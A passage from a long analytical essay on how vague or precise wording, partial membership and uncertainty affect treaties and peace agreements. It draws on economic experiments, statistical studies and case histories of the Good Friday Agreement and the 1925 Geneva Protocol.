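Three self-interested players should accept 23.3 each instead of 20, even though the fourth gets 44. This is the smallest worthwhile coalition, which Barrett's theory predicts. But when exactly three players volunteered, which happened 65 times, they founded the organisation only 23 percent of the time. When all four volunteered, they founded it 69 percent of the time, rising to 94 percent in the last five of the 20 rounds.

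Overall, groups in this version had an organisation in 43 percent of rounds, and 83 percent of those organisations included everyone. In the 0.65 version, where two members were enough to make an organisation worthwhile, groups had an organisation in 60 percent of rounds, and 68 percent of those organisations included everyone.

The option to found an organisation more than doubled average contributions in the 0.4 version, from 5.0 points without it to 10.6. In the 0.65 version, the average was 14.1 with the option and 12.4 without it, a difference that could be due to chance. Failing to form an organisation may also have lowered contributions in that version. Players who had the option but didn't form one contributed only 8.5, though the evidence for this drop is weaker.

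Kosfeld and colleagues attribute the rejections to a dislike of unfair outcomes, but players may also have had other reasons. In the 0.4 version, players without an organisation still contributed 4.2 points on average, which left each of them with about 22.5. Rejecting a three-member organisation therefore lowered a player's payoff by less than one point. The same four people also played together for all 20 rounds, so rejecting a partial organisation could push the fourth player to join later. The growing number of four-member organisations fits both this explanation and the one about fairness.

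Either way, the result complicates what the models imply about minimum participation clauses. In the models, a demand that everybody join is an empty threat, but these players carried out the threat about three times in four. Their refusals probably helped produce full membership in some groups, but also left many rounds with no organisation.

### Exact pledges and an uncertain danger line

In theory, a danger threshold can keep a large group cooperating if its members know roughly where it is. *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2014) measured how precisely they need to know its location.

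Five hundred students in Magdeburg, Germany, played in 50 groups of ten. Each player could buy up to ten chips at €0.10 each and up to ten more at €1 each, and every chip bought paid €0.05 to each member of the group. If the group bought too few chips, every member lost €15. The number needed to avoid this loss was either exactly 150 or somewhere in a range centred on 150. When it was a range, a computerised wheel picked the number after everyone had paid.

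Each player would leave with €32.50 if all of them bought 15 chips and the threshold was 150. They would each leave with €20 if everyone bought only the cheap chips, and €16 if nobody bought any. These totals include a €20 allowance that players could not spend.

Barrett and Dannenberg calculated in advance where cooperation should break down. If the other nine players buy their share of the chips needed for complete safety, a player who skips one expensive chip saves €1 but gives up the €0.05 it would have paid back, a net gain of €0.95. If the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere in a range of R chips, one missing chip raises the risk of losing €15 by 1/R. The player therefore gains on average by skipping the chip if 15/R is less than 0.95, so R must exceed about 15.8.

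| Safe number of chips | Groups certain to avoid the loss | Players who bought at least as many chips as they pledged |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | 0 of 10 | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | 0 of 10 | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | 0 of 10 | 18% |

The other six groups in the second row still had at least a 30 percent chance of avoiding the loss. In the three rows below it, where the range exceeds 15.8, every group but one was certain to suffer the loss, and that one reduced its risk by only 7 percent. Players in those rows still contributed more than the zero predicted from self-interest, partly because the cheap chips cost so little.

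All the players announced their pledges as exact numbers before buying, so clear wording cannot explain why 98 percent kept their pledges in one condition and 18 percent in another. Players kept their pledges when buying less would have lost them money. In a questionnaire, players with a narrow range said they mostly used pledges to signal their intentions, while those with a wide range said they mostly used them to get others to contribute.

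The formula also implies that cooperation could survive less uncertainty if compliance cost more. If an expensive chip cost €1.60 instead of €1, the greatest uncertainty at which cooperation could survive would fall from 15.8 to about 9.7. The range of 145 to 155, which is 10 wide, would then exceed that limit, even though the danger and the pledges were the same. Barrett and Dannenberg did not run this version.

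An uncertain threshold is only partly like a vague word. The wheel settled the threshold beyond dispute, but parties to a treaty against "dangerous" pollution can still disagree about the boundary after the damage is done. Unlike the students, they also do not know how likely each possible boundary is. In a related experiment, cooperation suffered particularly badly when players did not know the probabilities, though groups did better if members showed early that they were willing to share the burden.

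Even so, *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* reviews these experiments and reports that people cooperate more when they face an uncertain threshold than when there is no threshold. A treaty that names a danger without defining it may likewise get more effort from its members than one that only asks them to do better. But in these experiments the extra effort was seldom enough to prevent the loss.

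### How much to ask of members

If a demanding agreement attracts few members, negotiators might ask for less to attract more. *On the Formation of Coalitions to Provide Public Goods* (Dannenberg, Lange and Sturm, 2010) compared several ways of setting members' duties. Few players joined when the rules required members to contribute whatever was best for the coalition as a whole. Lowering the requirement did not attract more players, although theory predicted it would.

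More players joined, and members contributed more, when members set the requirement themselves. Each member proposed a minimum contribution, and the lowest proposal became binding on all. If three members proposed 4, 10 and 16, each would have to give at least 4. The equivalent on the river would be a duty to stop the factories by 80 at the latest, a clear minimum that A and B could treat as a starting point.

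But some players still stayed out, and the inequality between insiders and outsiders made members less willing to contribute. When the experimenters made everyone take part in setting the minimum, groups often came close to the best possible result. The published version, *Participation and Commitment in Voluntary Coalitions to Provide Public Goods* (Dannenberg, Lange and Sturm, 2014), describes a trade-off between participation and commitment, and its conclusion largely agrees with the pessimistic models.

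This differs from the Amsterdam result, where most organisations that players founded included everyone. One likely reason is that a single volunteer in Amsterdam could veto an organisation that left anyone out, so staying out was riskier.

*Coalition Formation and Voting In Public Goods Games* (2012) compares unanimity, a qualified majority and a simple majority as ways for coalition members to decide how much they must give. The rule changed how many people joined and how much they committed, but total welfare did not differ significantly. Letting a majority overrule the most reluctant member may therefore produce a deeper agreement without improving the outcome.

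### Retaliation after disappointed expectations

Some agreements leave an important decision until after signing. The economists Oliver Hart and John Moore proposed that a contract shapes what each party later feels entitled to. If the contract leaves the outcome open, each party may expect the end of the range that favors it, and a disappointed party may retaliate by doing the job badly.

Ernst Fehr, Oliver Hart and Christian Zehnder tested this idea in *Contracts as Reference Points* (2011). Buyers chose between a rigid and a flexible contract, and sellers competed for the contract in an auction. The rigid contract fixed the price, while the flexible one set a range from which the buyer picked a price after both sides had learned the seller's costs. Costs had a one-in-five chance of being high, in which case a rigid contract led to no trade because the fixed price was too low.

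The seller then chose normal or low quality. Low quality was worth 40 points less to the buyer and cost the seller 5 points more, so a purely self-interested seller would never choose it. Sellers chose it about 6 percent of the time under rigid contracts and about a quarter of the time under flexible ones, even though buyers with flexible contracts paid more on average when costs were low. Buyers chose rigid contracts about half the time, despite the risk of losing the trade.

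Both sides knew the limits of the price range, so it was not vague. But as with a vague clause, they had postponed the hardest question, and disappointment followed once somebody answered it. For governments, the equivalent of low quality might be late reports or inspectors who do the minimum. Such retaliation is rarely a provable breach, so it is easy to carry out and hard to punish.

This may not apply to treaties. In a follow-up published in 2009, before the main results appeared in print, the same three economists found that contracts did not work as reference points when competition had not set the terms, and diplomats don't set terms by auction. In later work they let the parties add informal agreements and renegotiate, which is closer to diplomacy. Both options changed how people judged the outcome, but the basic pattern held. The original terms in that work still came from a market.

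### From students to governments and companies

Participants in Amsterdam earned about €24 on average for a two-hour session, and the disaster in Magdeburg cost each player €15. With stakes this small, the results are not a basis for expecting governments to reject partial agreements 77 percent of the time or companies to keep 18 percent of their pledges.

A result that follows from the structure of the payoffs is more likely to carry over to governments. Whether a player gains by withholding a chip depends on the size of the loss compared with the cost of preventing it, and that comparison works the same way whether the stakes are a few euros or billions. But the students could read the loss, the cost and the range of the threshold from their instructions, while governments have to estimate all three and may disagree about each.

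The preference for organisations that include everyone could carry over less well to companies. A student who rejected an unequal organisation gave up less than a point of her own money, while company directors answer to shareholders for profits they turn down, so they might accept a partial agreement that students would refuse. But a company that stays out of a safety agreement may take its rivals' customers, whereas an outsider in Amsterdam took nothing from the members by keeping its points. That would make companies more reluctant than students to go ahead without everyone.

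Kosfeld and colleagues point to similar arguments among governments. After the United States rejected the Kyoto Protocol in 2001, Australia's environment minister, Robert Hill, said he did not think it could succeed without the Americans. Yet a large partial coalition formed without either country, and the protocol took effect in 2005. Its rules let each state decide for itself whether to ratify, whereas the laboratory rules required a unanimous vote.

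Only the satellite trial gave participants a task close to their real or future work. Canfil found no reliable difference between participants who had practised law and those who had not, which is some reassurance about using students. But the median age was 25, and nearly all were training or had trained at American law schools. Real governments can also choose which lawyers to consult and can ignore their advice.

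Changes over time are the hardest thing to reproduce in an experiment. Costs rose after signing only in the trading experiment, where a single random draw set them. In the public goods games, payoffs stayed the same throughout, and no player grew stronger than the others. The sessions were also far too short for an election to replace the people who had made the promise.

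## Statistical comparisons of treaties and peace agreements

Real agreements last long enough for costs to rise and governments to change. *(Re)discovering the continent*, the opening chapter of a 2016 book by the political scientist Barbara Koremenos, puts the number of international agreements and updates in force at nearly 200,000. But researchers can't randomly assign the wording of these agreements the way Canfil did with the satellite treaty, and they have to convert the wording into numbers before they can compare it.

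### Turning wording into a number

Length is a poor guide to vagueness, though it is the easiest thing to count. The precise clause "Factories must stop at 60" is shorter than most vague ones. In the founding treaties of 76 international organisations, the share of vague sentences was only weakly related to the number of sentences.

That share comes from a computer search for 54 words. Seven are words that scholars associate with imprecision ("appropriate", "reasonable", "critical", "necessary", "essential", "substantial" and "adequate"), and the rest are synonyms. A sentence counts as vague if it contains any of the 54. On average, 9.3 percent of a treaty's sentences meet this test.

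The search is repeatable, but it finds vagueness only where drafters used familiar vague words. The withdrawal clause of Resolution 242 contains none of the seven words, and the argument over it concerns a missing "the". The founding declaration of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations scores zero, although it contains few definite duties.

Human readers can catch such cases, but they disagree. In 2000, Abbott and colleagues described the European Union as highly precise, while in 2019 Hooghe and colleagues wrote of its "studied imprecision". Koremenos and Hong (2012), in *Explaining Away the Human Rights Dummy*, tried to limit this problem. Two trained coders rated the precision of each of 234 agreements on a four-point scale. Another coder then checked all the ratings and changed 15 percent of them, all but one by a single point.

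The coders rated precision by how easy it would be to tell whether a party was complying. That suits a study of compliance, but it does not separate vague clauses from ambiguous or general ones. The Antarctic Treaty's ban on "any measures of a military nature" was rated only "somewhat precise", although Canfil's experiment suggests that such broad bans work best when new inventions appear. Each agreement also gets one overall rating, so a single disputed clause in an otherwise exact treaty may barely change the rating. Kassab and Zaki's scores for environmental treaties combine even more features, including monitoring and sanctions.

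### When states choose imprecise terms

Koremenos and Hong drew their agreements at random from the United Nations Treaty Series, where governments register treaties.

| Subject | Agreements | Somewhat or very vague | Very precise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economics | 103 | 2% | 36% |
| Security | 47 | 19% | 36% |
| Environment | 43 | 30% | 21% |
| Human rights | 41 | 39% | 15% |

Koremenos (2016), in *(Im)precision and reservations*, rejects the conclusion sceptics might draw from the last row, that human rights treaties are empty, as she and Hong had done earlier. Their explanation depends on two kinds of problem that negotiators may face. In a distribution problem, several deals are possible and the parties strongly prefer different ones. In a coordination problem, the parties must settle on exactly one outcome, or some of them would be better off with no agreement.

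Suppose two rival powers agree only to "reduce ballistic weapons". If one makes deep cuts and the other makes tiny ones, the first may wish it had never signed, so it will insist on numbers. With a treaty against child labour, a country that protects everyone under 18 would like its neighbour to do the same, but if the neighbour protects only those under 15, that is still better than nothing. So both can sign a treaty that leaves "child" undefined.

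Koremenos and Hong therefore expected imprecise wording where states face a distribution problem but no coordination problem. About half of the human rights agreements and none of the economic ones fit that description. Compared with such agreements, those with a coordination problem had roughly six times the odds of a higher precision rating. After Koremenos and Hong accounted for this and for the number of parties, the gap in precision between human rights and security agreements shrank by more than half and was no longer statistically significant.

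A distribution problem, in which the parties' preferences are opposed, did not by itself predict vague wording. Opposed preferences are therefore not enough to explain constructive ambiguity, because the parties must also be able to live with each other's readings. Resolution 242 fits this account poorly. Koremenos and Hong treat borders as a standard case in which preferences are opposed and the parties cannot live with each other's readings, which should have led to a precise text. The drafters instead postponed the border question, and the parties have had trouble living with the result.

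The American Convention on Human Rights is a better example. It protects the right to life "in general, from the moment of conception". Twelve of the 23 members of the Organization of American States allowed abortion in some cases, and the words "in general" let every government tell its public that the text was compatible with its own law.

A vague treaty can still require other states to change. Koremenos and Hong imagine two countries whose standards on women's rights are 8 and 6 out of 10. Each would rather have no treaty than change its own laws, but both want to raise standards elsewhere. Wording loose enough to cover both 6 and 8 lets the two drafters keep their laws but requires a country at 3 to improve if it joins. The treaty therefore has depth only for the country at 3.

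A state whose position is too far from the others' for any shared wording can enter a reservation, a formal statement that it does not accept a particular provision. Fifteen states entered reservations to the adoption article of the Convention on the Rights of the Child. Several were Islamic states whose family law provides for long-term care of a child without adoption. A reservation shows the other parties exactly what a state has declined, which a vague clause conceals.

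Vague agreements are also more likely to send disputes to an international body, according to an analysis by Koremenos that the 2012 paper cites.

The coders had to infer what problem the negotiators faced, partly from the agreement itself. Except for Koremenos, who took part in both, different people coded the problems and the wording. A coder who knows that a text is vague may more readily see a problem that vagueness would solve. The sample also leaves out failed talks, so it can show where states use imprecise terms, but not how often talks would have failed without them.

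### Firm and flexible wording in one document

If negotiators save vague wording for the hardest subjects, states may ignore vague clauses because the subjects are hard rather than because the wording is vague. A fair test needs an agreement whose drafters did not match the wording to the difficulty of the subject. Linos and Pegram (2016) found an agreement that nearly meets this condition in *The Language of Compromise in International Agreements*.

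The Paris Principles of 1991 describe how a country should set up a national human rights institution, such as a commission that investigates complaints. They came out of a three-day workshop that few people expected to produce a document. Four representatives of existing institutions, from Australia, France, Mexico and the Philippines, drafted the text behind the scenes, and the meeting adopted it without debate. The four knew little about the ombudsmen common in Latin America, so the text often used weak wording for features typical of those offices or omitted them. The UN General Assembly endorsed the text in 1993 without changes or a vote.

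Linos and Pegram listed 22 safeguards that make such an institution more independent or more powerful. The Principles firmly recommend eight of them, including the power to open investigations. They recommend nine others in flexible terms, including the power to compel testimony, and omit five, including protection from dismissal without cause. The firmly worded safeguards do not seem to have been easier to put in place than the flexible ones. Institutions founded before 1991 had, on average, 63 percent of the safeguards that later received firm wording and 64 percent of those that received flexible wording. Experts rated the two groups almost equally hard to put in place, though they thought the firm ones slightly more important.

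Institutions founded after the meeting had an estimated 0.55 probability of having a given safeguard if the Principles omitted it and 0.74 if they firmly recommended it. Flexible wording made no detectable difference compared with leaving the safeguard out. Linos and Pegram also compared institutions from before and after the meeting. They had data on 107 countries, but gaps reduced the main comparison to 90.

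| Wording and type of government | Before 1991 meeting | After |
|---|---|---|
| Firm, democracies | 0.65 | 0.76 |
| Firm, authoritarian states | 0.65 | 0.81 |
| Flexible, democracies | 0.65 | 0.64 |
| Flexible, authoritarian states | 0.64 | 0.44 |

Linos and Pegram suggest that authoritarian governments wanted to look respectable without creating a strong watchdog, so they put their effort into safeguards whose absence critics could easily point out and cut back on the others. If so, a flexible clause in an otherwise firm agreement can be worse than useless, because governments learn from it which safeguards they can cut back on.

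The evidence that flexible wording did harm is considerably weaker than the evidence that firm wording helped. The authoritarian comparison covers only 30 countries, and 21 of them seem to have founded their institutions after the meeting, leaving about nine from before. Safeguards that the Principles never mentioned also became rarer in authoritarian states, though the decline was not statistically significant. Newer authoritarian institutions may have been weaker in general, except where firm wording kept safeguards in place.

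The study also counts vague terms, options and caveats as flexible. Most of the flexible provisions say "may" where the firm ones say "shall". An option can be clear, so the results are better evidence about optional duties than about vague ones. They also concern what governments wrote into an institution's charter rather than how those governments treat people.

### Whether high compliance is good news

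The legal scholars Abram and Antonia Chayes argued in *On Compliance* (1993) that states generally mean to keep their treaties, and usually fall short because of unclear terms, a lack of money or trained officials, or the time it takes to change an economy or a bureaucracy. They wanted treaty bodies to respond with clarification, reporting and technical help, and saw little use for sanctions.

The political scientists George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom replied in 1996 that good compliance records often come from shallow agreements, which require little that states had not already planned to do, as with the fishing treaty's limit of 110 tonnes. Members can gain more by cheating on a deeper agreement, so Downs and his colleagues expected deeper agreements to need stronger penalties.

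A high compliance rate cannot settle this debate, since both sides predict one. They disagree about what happens when an agreement requires a large sacrifice and nobody can impose a penalty. The Chayeses' view implies that clear terms and practical help should still improve compliance considerably, while the other view implies that clear terms would mainly make breaches easier to see.

The evidence on the Paris Principles partly supports both the Chayeses and Downs and his colleagues. Firm wording influenced governments even though the text was non-binding, no court enforced it, and independent watchdogs are a real burden for an authoritarian government. That supports the Chayeses on the importance of wording. But if authoritarian governments did trim the optional safeguards, they understood what the Principles called for. They complied where failure would be visible, as Downs and his colleagues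 would expect of a government weighing gains and losses. Foreign governments and lenders can also reward a good human rights record, so penalties were not entirely absent.

### Promises about currency restrictions

Research on the International Monetary Fund shows the selection effect behind this dispute most clearly. A member that accepts Article VIII of the Fund's founding treaty agrees not to restrict payments for current transactions, such as imports, without the Fund's approval. Members could delay accepting the article, so researchers can compare those that had accepted it with those that had not. Simmons (2000), in *International Law and State Behavior*, found that governments that had accepted it were less likely to impose restrictions, and argued that they cared about their reputation for keeping commitments.

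Alternatively, the governments that accepted may have been the ones that could easily comply. In an invented example, 60 countries have sound finances and 60 have shaky ones. Most of the sound ones sign, most of the shaky ones do not, and the treaty has no effect on anyone. The table shows how many countries restrict payments in a given year.

| Finances | Signed | Did not sign |
|---|---|---|
| Sound | 10% of 48 | 10% of 12 |
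| Shaky | 50% of 12 | 50% of 48 |
| All countries | 18% | 42% |

The treaty's true effect is zero, but the 24-point gap in the bottom row makes it look powerful. If signing halved each country's chance of imposing restrictions, the rate among signatories would fall from 18 to 9 percent, and the gap would grow to 33 points, more than three times the true effect of 9 points.

A researcher who can observe each country's finances can remove the error by comparing countries whose finances are similar. Simmons accounted for observable differences, but the remaining problem is differences that no dataset records, such as a finance minister's determination to keep trade open. Von Stein (2005), in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, used a statistical model designed to estimate how such hidden factors influence both signing and complying. With that correction, the commitment itself seemed to have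 little constraining effect.

Simmons and Hopkins (2005), in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, answered that a treaty can both attract states that are likely to comply and hold them to their promise later. They objected that the new model relied on strong assumptions about how the hidden factors are distributed. They also calculated that selection bias explained little of the difference between the two estimates, which would mean that most of it came from the choice of method. Their own method matched signatories with non-signatories that looked similar, which needs weaker assumptions but cannot correct for unmeasured differences.

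Partners in an agreement also need to know whether a promise outlasts the government that made it. Warren and two co-authors, who also used matching, found that partisan shifts in a country's executive, whether to the left or to the right, affected compliance. The effect of accepting Article VIII depended on such shifts.

These comparisons all concerned a fairly definite duty. If Article VIII had called for "reasonable" payment policies, each researcher would have had to decide what "reasonable" meant before judging which governments were in breach, and two researchers could have reported different compliance rates from the same facts.

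### Peace settlements that leave out an armed group

Civil wars often involve several rebel groups, and a government may make peace with only some of them. Many scholars thought such deals were dangerous. Fen Hampson, for example, wrote in 1996 that it was essential for every warring party to have a seat at the negotiating table.

Nilsson (2008), in *Partial Peace*, followed 82 peace agreements from 40 internal conflicts after the Cold War to see whether fighting resumed. She used a Cox proportional hazards model, which estimates how a feature of an agreement, such as the absence of one group, changes the risk that peace will break down at any given time if it has lasted until then.

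Leaving a group out of an agreement did not detectably raise the chance that the government and the rebels who signed would return to fighting each other, even when the excluded group kept fighting. It did reduce the prospects for peace in the conflict as a whole, because excluded groups were more likely to fight than signatories were.

Nilsson's explanation is that the signatories knew who was missing, could expect the outsiders to keep fighting, and signed only if the deal was worth having anyway. This is a selection effect, because parties that an outsider's attacks would have ruined may never have signed, and so do not appear in the data. The finding is encouraging for negotiators who can get a partial deal, but it does not imply that they could leave out any group they liked.

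The argument also covers only outsiders whom the signatories could identify when they signed. It is weaker for a party that leaves later or a faction that splits off, since the others could not have allowed for it in the same way. A settlement also counts as peaceful among its signatories as long as they are not fighting. A government that made peace with a rebel group and then ignored every promised reform would meet this standard, though few of its partners would say it had complied.

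Stephen Stedman had studied the problem through cases in *Spoiler Problems in Peace Processes* (1997). He defined spoilers as leaders and parties who believe that a negotiated peace threatens their power, worldview or interests and who use violence to undermine it. Some attack from outside an agreement, while others sign and then cheat. The Khmer Rouge signed Cambodia's 1991 settlement, then refused to disarm and boycotted the 1993 election, which went ahead without it. Nilsson did not test Stedman's idea directly, because she treated every warring party as a potential spoiler and did not separate attacks aimed at the settlement from other fighting.

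In *Sabotaging the Peace* (2002), Andrew Kydd and Barbara Walter examined terrorist attacks on peace agreements. Of fourteen civil-war agreements from 1988 to 1998, the parties carried out 25 percent of those that met with terrorist violence and 60 percent of the rest. With so few agreements, one or two different outcomes would change those figures a good deal. Kydd and Walter argue that an attack makes one side wonder whether its partner could have stopped the extremists and chose not to, and that the danger to the agreement is greatest when the partner looks strong enough to have prevented the attack.

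This can be consistent with Nilsson's result. Signatories learn little about each other from violence by a group that everyone knew to be outside the deal. They learn more from violence that a signatory might have prevented, though vague duties would make it harder to interpret. If a government has promised only to make "reasonable efforts" against armed groups, its partners cannot easily tell whether an attack reflects bad faith or bad luck. Neither study compares agreements by how clearly they defined such duties. Koremenos and Hong measured wording but did not record which important states were missing.

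The closest thing to a joint test is James Morrow's 2007 study of the treatment of prisoners of war. As Koremenos and Hong report, he examined how closely each side's conduct matched its enemy's. Legal clarity had no discernible effect on this reciprocity when both sides had ratified the relevant treaty, but it had a highly significant effect when at least one had not. This pattern would make sense if states without a shared legal duty rely more on retaliation, which works only when they can recognise a breach. But legal clarity can mean how plainly an act broke the rules as well as how precisely the rules were drafted, and armies at war can respond to each other's conduct far more directly than most parties to a treaty can.

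## Four agreements followed over time: Northern Ireland, chemical weapons, landmines and climate

Studies that compare many agreements usually record each one's wording and outcome only once. Case histories can follow what happens in between, as parties argue over a clause, reinterpret it or walk out. Each of the four cases here covers what the drafters left unclear, who was outside the agreement, what happened when it became harder to keep, and who settled its meaning. The chemical weapons case involves two treaties, so there are five texts in all.

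| Agreement | Wording | Important outsiders |
|---|---|---|
| Northern Ireland, 1998 | Unclear about who had to disarm, and when | Democratic Unionist Party, republican splinter groups |
| Geneva Protocol, 1925 | General, with a disputed edge | United States until 1975 |
| Chemical Weapons Convention, 1993 | A general ban plus precise lists | Egypt, Israel, North Korea, and Syria until 2013 |
| Ottawa landmine convention, 1997 | Precise | United States, Russia, China, India, Pakistan, Israel |
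| Paris Agreement, 2015 | Each party sets its own pledge | United States in 2020–21 and since January 2026 |

### Northern Ireland's unclear duty to disarm

The Good Friday Agreement of April 1998 largely ended a thirty-year conflict over whether Northern Ireland should remain in the United Kingdom. Unionists, mostly Protestant, wanted it to stay, while nationalists, mostly Catholic, wanted a united Ireland. The more militant nationalists called themselves republicans. The two sides agreed to govern the region together. Their hardest remaining problem was disarming the paramilitary groups, above all the Irish Republican Army (IRA), whose political ally Sinn Féin took part in the talks.

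In the British-Irish Council's *Agreement reached in the Multi-Party negotiations*, the parties undertake to work in good faith with an independent disarmament commission and to "use any influence they may have" to get all paramilitary groups disarmed. The target was two years after the referendums on the agreement, "in the context of the implementation of the overall settlement". Sinn Féin maintained that it was separate from the IRA, so it could claim to have promised only to use its influence. The phrase "in the context of" also left open whether the IRA had to disarm before, alongside or after the other reforms.

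The Quill Project's *Decommissioning*, an undated draft from the talks, has a firmer clause that would start disarmament "as soon as the agreement comes into force". The negotiators had therefore considered a clearer sentence and left it out, much as the Security Council passed over drafts containing the word "all" in 1967. London Review of Books' *Creatively Ambiguous* reports a later explanation by Jonathan Powell, British prime minister Tony Blair's chief of staff, that the vaguer wording let republicans hear that disarmament wasn't required and unionists hear that it was essential. The essay calls this a deception.

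The agreement was much clearer about prisoners. It required Britain to release qualifying paramilitary prisoners within two years, and Britain had freed nearly all of them by the summer of 2000. The target date for disarmament passed that May without the IRA giving up any weapons. It gave up its first in October 2001 and its last in September 2005, the completion date in doc.surf's *Decommissioning in Northern Ireland*. Comparing two clauses of the same agreement removes many differences besides clarity, but not all of them. Britain could release the prisoners itself, while disarmament depended on an underground army whose leaders feared a split.

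Each side read the agreement as requiring the other to make the next move. David Trimble, leader of the Ulster Unionist Party, then the largest unionist party, wanted the IRA to begin disarming before he would share power with Sinn Féin. The agreement contained no such condition, but he relied on a private letter that Blair had written to win his support for it. Peace Accords Matrix's *Disarmament* describes the resulting delay. Trimble refused to form a government after the 1998 elections, and an attempt in April 1999 to set a date for disarmament also failed.

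Republicans answered that Britain was behind on its own obligations. The agreement promised a published strategy for reducing the army's presence, but Britain did not publish one. Leahy (2025), in *The Rocky Road to Decommissioning*, uses British and Irish government archives to argue that the IRA waited to disarm mainly because of this delay, slow police reform and unionist reluctance to share power. In June 1998 the British Army's commander in Northern Ireland told Irish officials "you'll not get me off those hills", referring to the watchtowers in a republican stronghold.

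Other historians think republicans kept their weapons to extract concessions. Leahy relies partly on interviews with republicans, who had reason to blame their delay on others, but Powell's memoir supports him on the army's reluctance. Both explanations can be partly right, because the agreement let each side describe its own delay as a response to the other's. Resolution 242 had created the same difficulty by not specifying whether withdrawal or peace should come first.

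### An outsider that competed for votes

The Democratic Unionist Party (DUP) had left the talks in 1997, when Sinn Féin joined them, and it campaigned against the agreement. The excluded groups Nilsson studied were rebels who could go on fighting, whereas the DUP could take Trimble's voters. The agreement therefore hurt him more politically with every month that passed without disarmament. In June 1999 he warned the British that pushing him too far could let extremists take over his party.

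Power-sharing finally began in December 1999, but Britain suspended it in February 2000 because the IRA had not started to disarm. In May the IRA promised to put its weapons "completely and verifiably" beyond use and agreed to let two foreign statesmen inspect its arms dumps. The regional government returned at the end of the month.

In the summer of 2001, after talks at Weston Park in England, the British and Irish governments named particular watchtowers and bases that Britain would demolish if the threat fell. Within days the IRA agreed on a method of disarming, and it took the first step in October. Leahy credits the Weston Park proposals. Others point to the arrest of three Irish republicans in Colombia that August and to the attacks of 11 September, which turned American opinion against armed groups. These events all fell within four months, so their dates alone cannot show how much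 each contributed. But the IRA had agreed to a method before the arrests and the attacks, which favours Leahy's view that 11 September sped up a decision already under way.

Britain suspended power-sharing again in October 2002, after police alleged that the IRA was spying inside the regional government. Blair then gave up on unclear wording. In *Finding a way through the crisis* (2002), a speech in Belfast that month, he said that the IRA's continued existence had become the biggest advantage held by unionists who rejected the agreement. At a press conference in May 2003 (Blair, *Transcript of Press Conference on the Peace Process by Tony Blair*, 2003), he said that "creative ambiguity" had once helped but no longer did.

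By then the two governments had listed what had to stop, including training, targeting, intelligence-gathering, buying weapons, punishment beatings and forcing people into exile. Sinn Féin's leader, Gerry Adams, replied that the IRA was determined there would be no activities that would undermine the peace process, and asked what part of "no activities" people did not understand. But because his statement covered only activities that would undermine the peace process, the IRA could decide for itself that a beating did not. Blair insisted on the list and postponed the regional election. The undated draft from the talks had condemned punishment attacks by name, but the final disarmament section omitted that paragraph.

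In the November 2003 election, the DUP overtook Trimble's party. In 2004 the two governments set up a commission to report publicly on paramilitary activity, so that the parties no longer had to rely on one another's accusations. The IRA ended its armed campaign in 2005 and completed its disarmament that September. In 2007 the DUP entered government with Sinn Féin. It had stayed outside the vague agreement and joined once the parties had resolved the agreement's main uncertainties, though by then it could also claim the post of first minister.

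Dingley (2005), in *Constructive Ambiguity and the Peace Process in Northern Ireland*, calls the bargain a surrender to terrorism that increased sectarianism, but he published this before the IRA had finished disarming. *Cooking the Fudge* (2009) concludes that ambiguity helped political progress but not relations between the two communities.

Deaths fell from 470 in 1972 to ten in the first nine and a half months of 2002, according to figures Blair cited. The agreement does not explain all of this fall, because the IRA had renewed its ceasefire in July 1997, nine months before the signing. The institutions have been less durable than the peace. Power-sharing stopped from 2017 to 2020 and again from 2022 to 2024, the second time because of a DUP boycott. PoliticsHome's *GFA Negotiator* reports that Powell urged the party to end it.

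### Tear gas in Vietnam

The Geneva Protocol of 1925 has fewer than 350 words and bans the use in war of "asphyxiating, poisonous or other gases" and anything "analogous". States disagreed about whether these general terms covered tear gas, which police forces use on crowds. The English phrase "other gases" seems to cover every gas, but the equally authentic French text has "similaires", which might cover only gases that resemble the poisonous ones. The protocol set up no court and no inspectors.

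The United States had signed the Geneva Protocol in 1925, but the Senate had not approved it. In March 1965 newspapers revealed that American and South Vietnamese forces were using riot-control agents in combat, including CS, a strong tear gas, and DM, which causes vomiting. Hungary told the UN General Assembly in 1966 that this violated the protocol, but the American government denied that it applied to such agents. Bunn, in *Banning Poison Gas and Germ Warfare*, considered whether the protocol's principles had become so widely accepted that they bound the United States anyway, and recommended that the Senate approve the protocol.

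Canfil, who tested general wording in a trial with lawyers, counts this episode as a success for such wording. In his account, President Johnson responded to the criticism by barring the army from using the agents without his permission. President Nixon's lawyers later concluded that most states read the protocol as covering tear gas, and his advisers feared that joining it while still using tear gas would make Americans look like lawbreakers. The United States therefore conceded the point, renounced tear gas in war, and joined in 1975.

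The record supports only part of this account. Johnson's restriction did not last, and commanders had regained their authority by the end of 1965. American forces went on to use thousands of tonnes of CS. An internal government study, *US Policy on Chemical and Biological Warfare and Agents* (1969), lists the combat use of tear gas and herbicides among the causes of continuing controversy. The protocol did little to stop American troops from using the gas while they were fighting and wanted it.

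President Ford signed the ratification on 22 January 1975, and on 8 April he issued an order renouncing "certain uses" of riot-control agents and herbicides in war, as the US State Department's *Editorial Note* records. American combat troops had left Vietnam two years earlier, so the United States gave up far less than it would have in 1968. The order renounced only first use and allowed defensive uses to save lives, such as rescuing downed aircrews or repelling attackers who hide behind civilians. Arms Control Law's *‘Tear-gas’: authorised at home, banned in war?* (2020) points out that the list of permitted uses is open-ended.

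The United States changed its policy but kept its legal interpretation of the protocol. According to the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), the American position is that the protocol does not apply to riot-control agents and herbicides.

Canfil also goes too far in writing that states always interpreted the protocol expansively. The General Assembly endorsed a broad interpretation in December 1969 by 80 votes to 3, but 36 states abstained. Two months later the British foreign secretary told Parliament that the protocol covered older tear gases but not CS, because CS was not harmful to people. Japan ratified the protocol in May 1970, after its foreign minister had said that it did not prohibit riot-control agents. FAS describes both statements as supporting the American view. Britain had accepted the general rule and then exempted a new invention from it, although Canfil expects general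 wording to make such exemptions hard to defend.

Even so, the protocol influenced an outsider. The United States wanted to join to help shape later arms control talks, but it could not comfortably do so while using tear gas as it had in Vietnam. According to Canfil, later proposals to use riot-control agents in Afghanistan failed. *The 1925 Geneva Protocol* (2025) reports that most countries and legal scholars now regard the protocol as customary law that binds every state.

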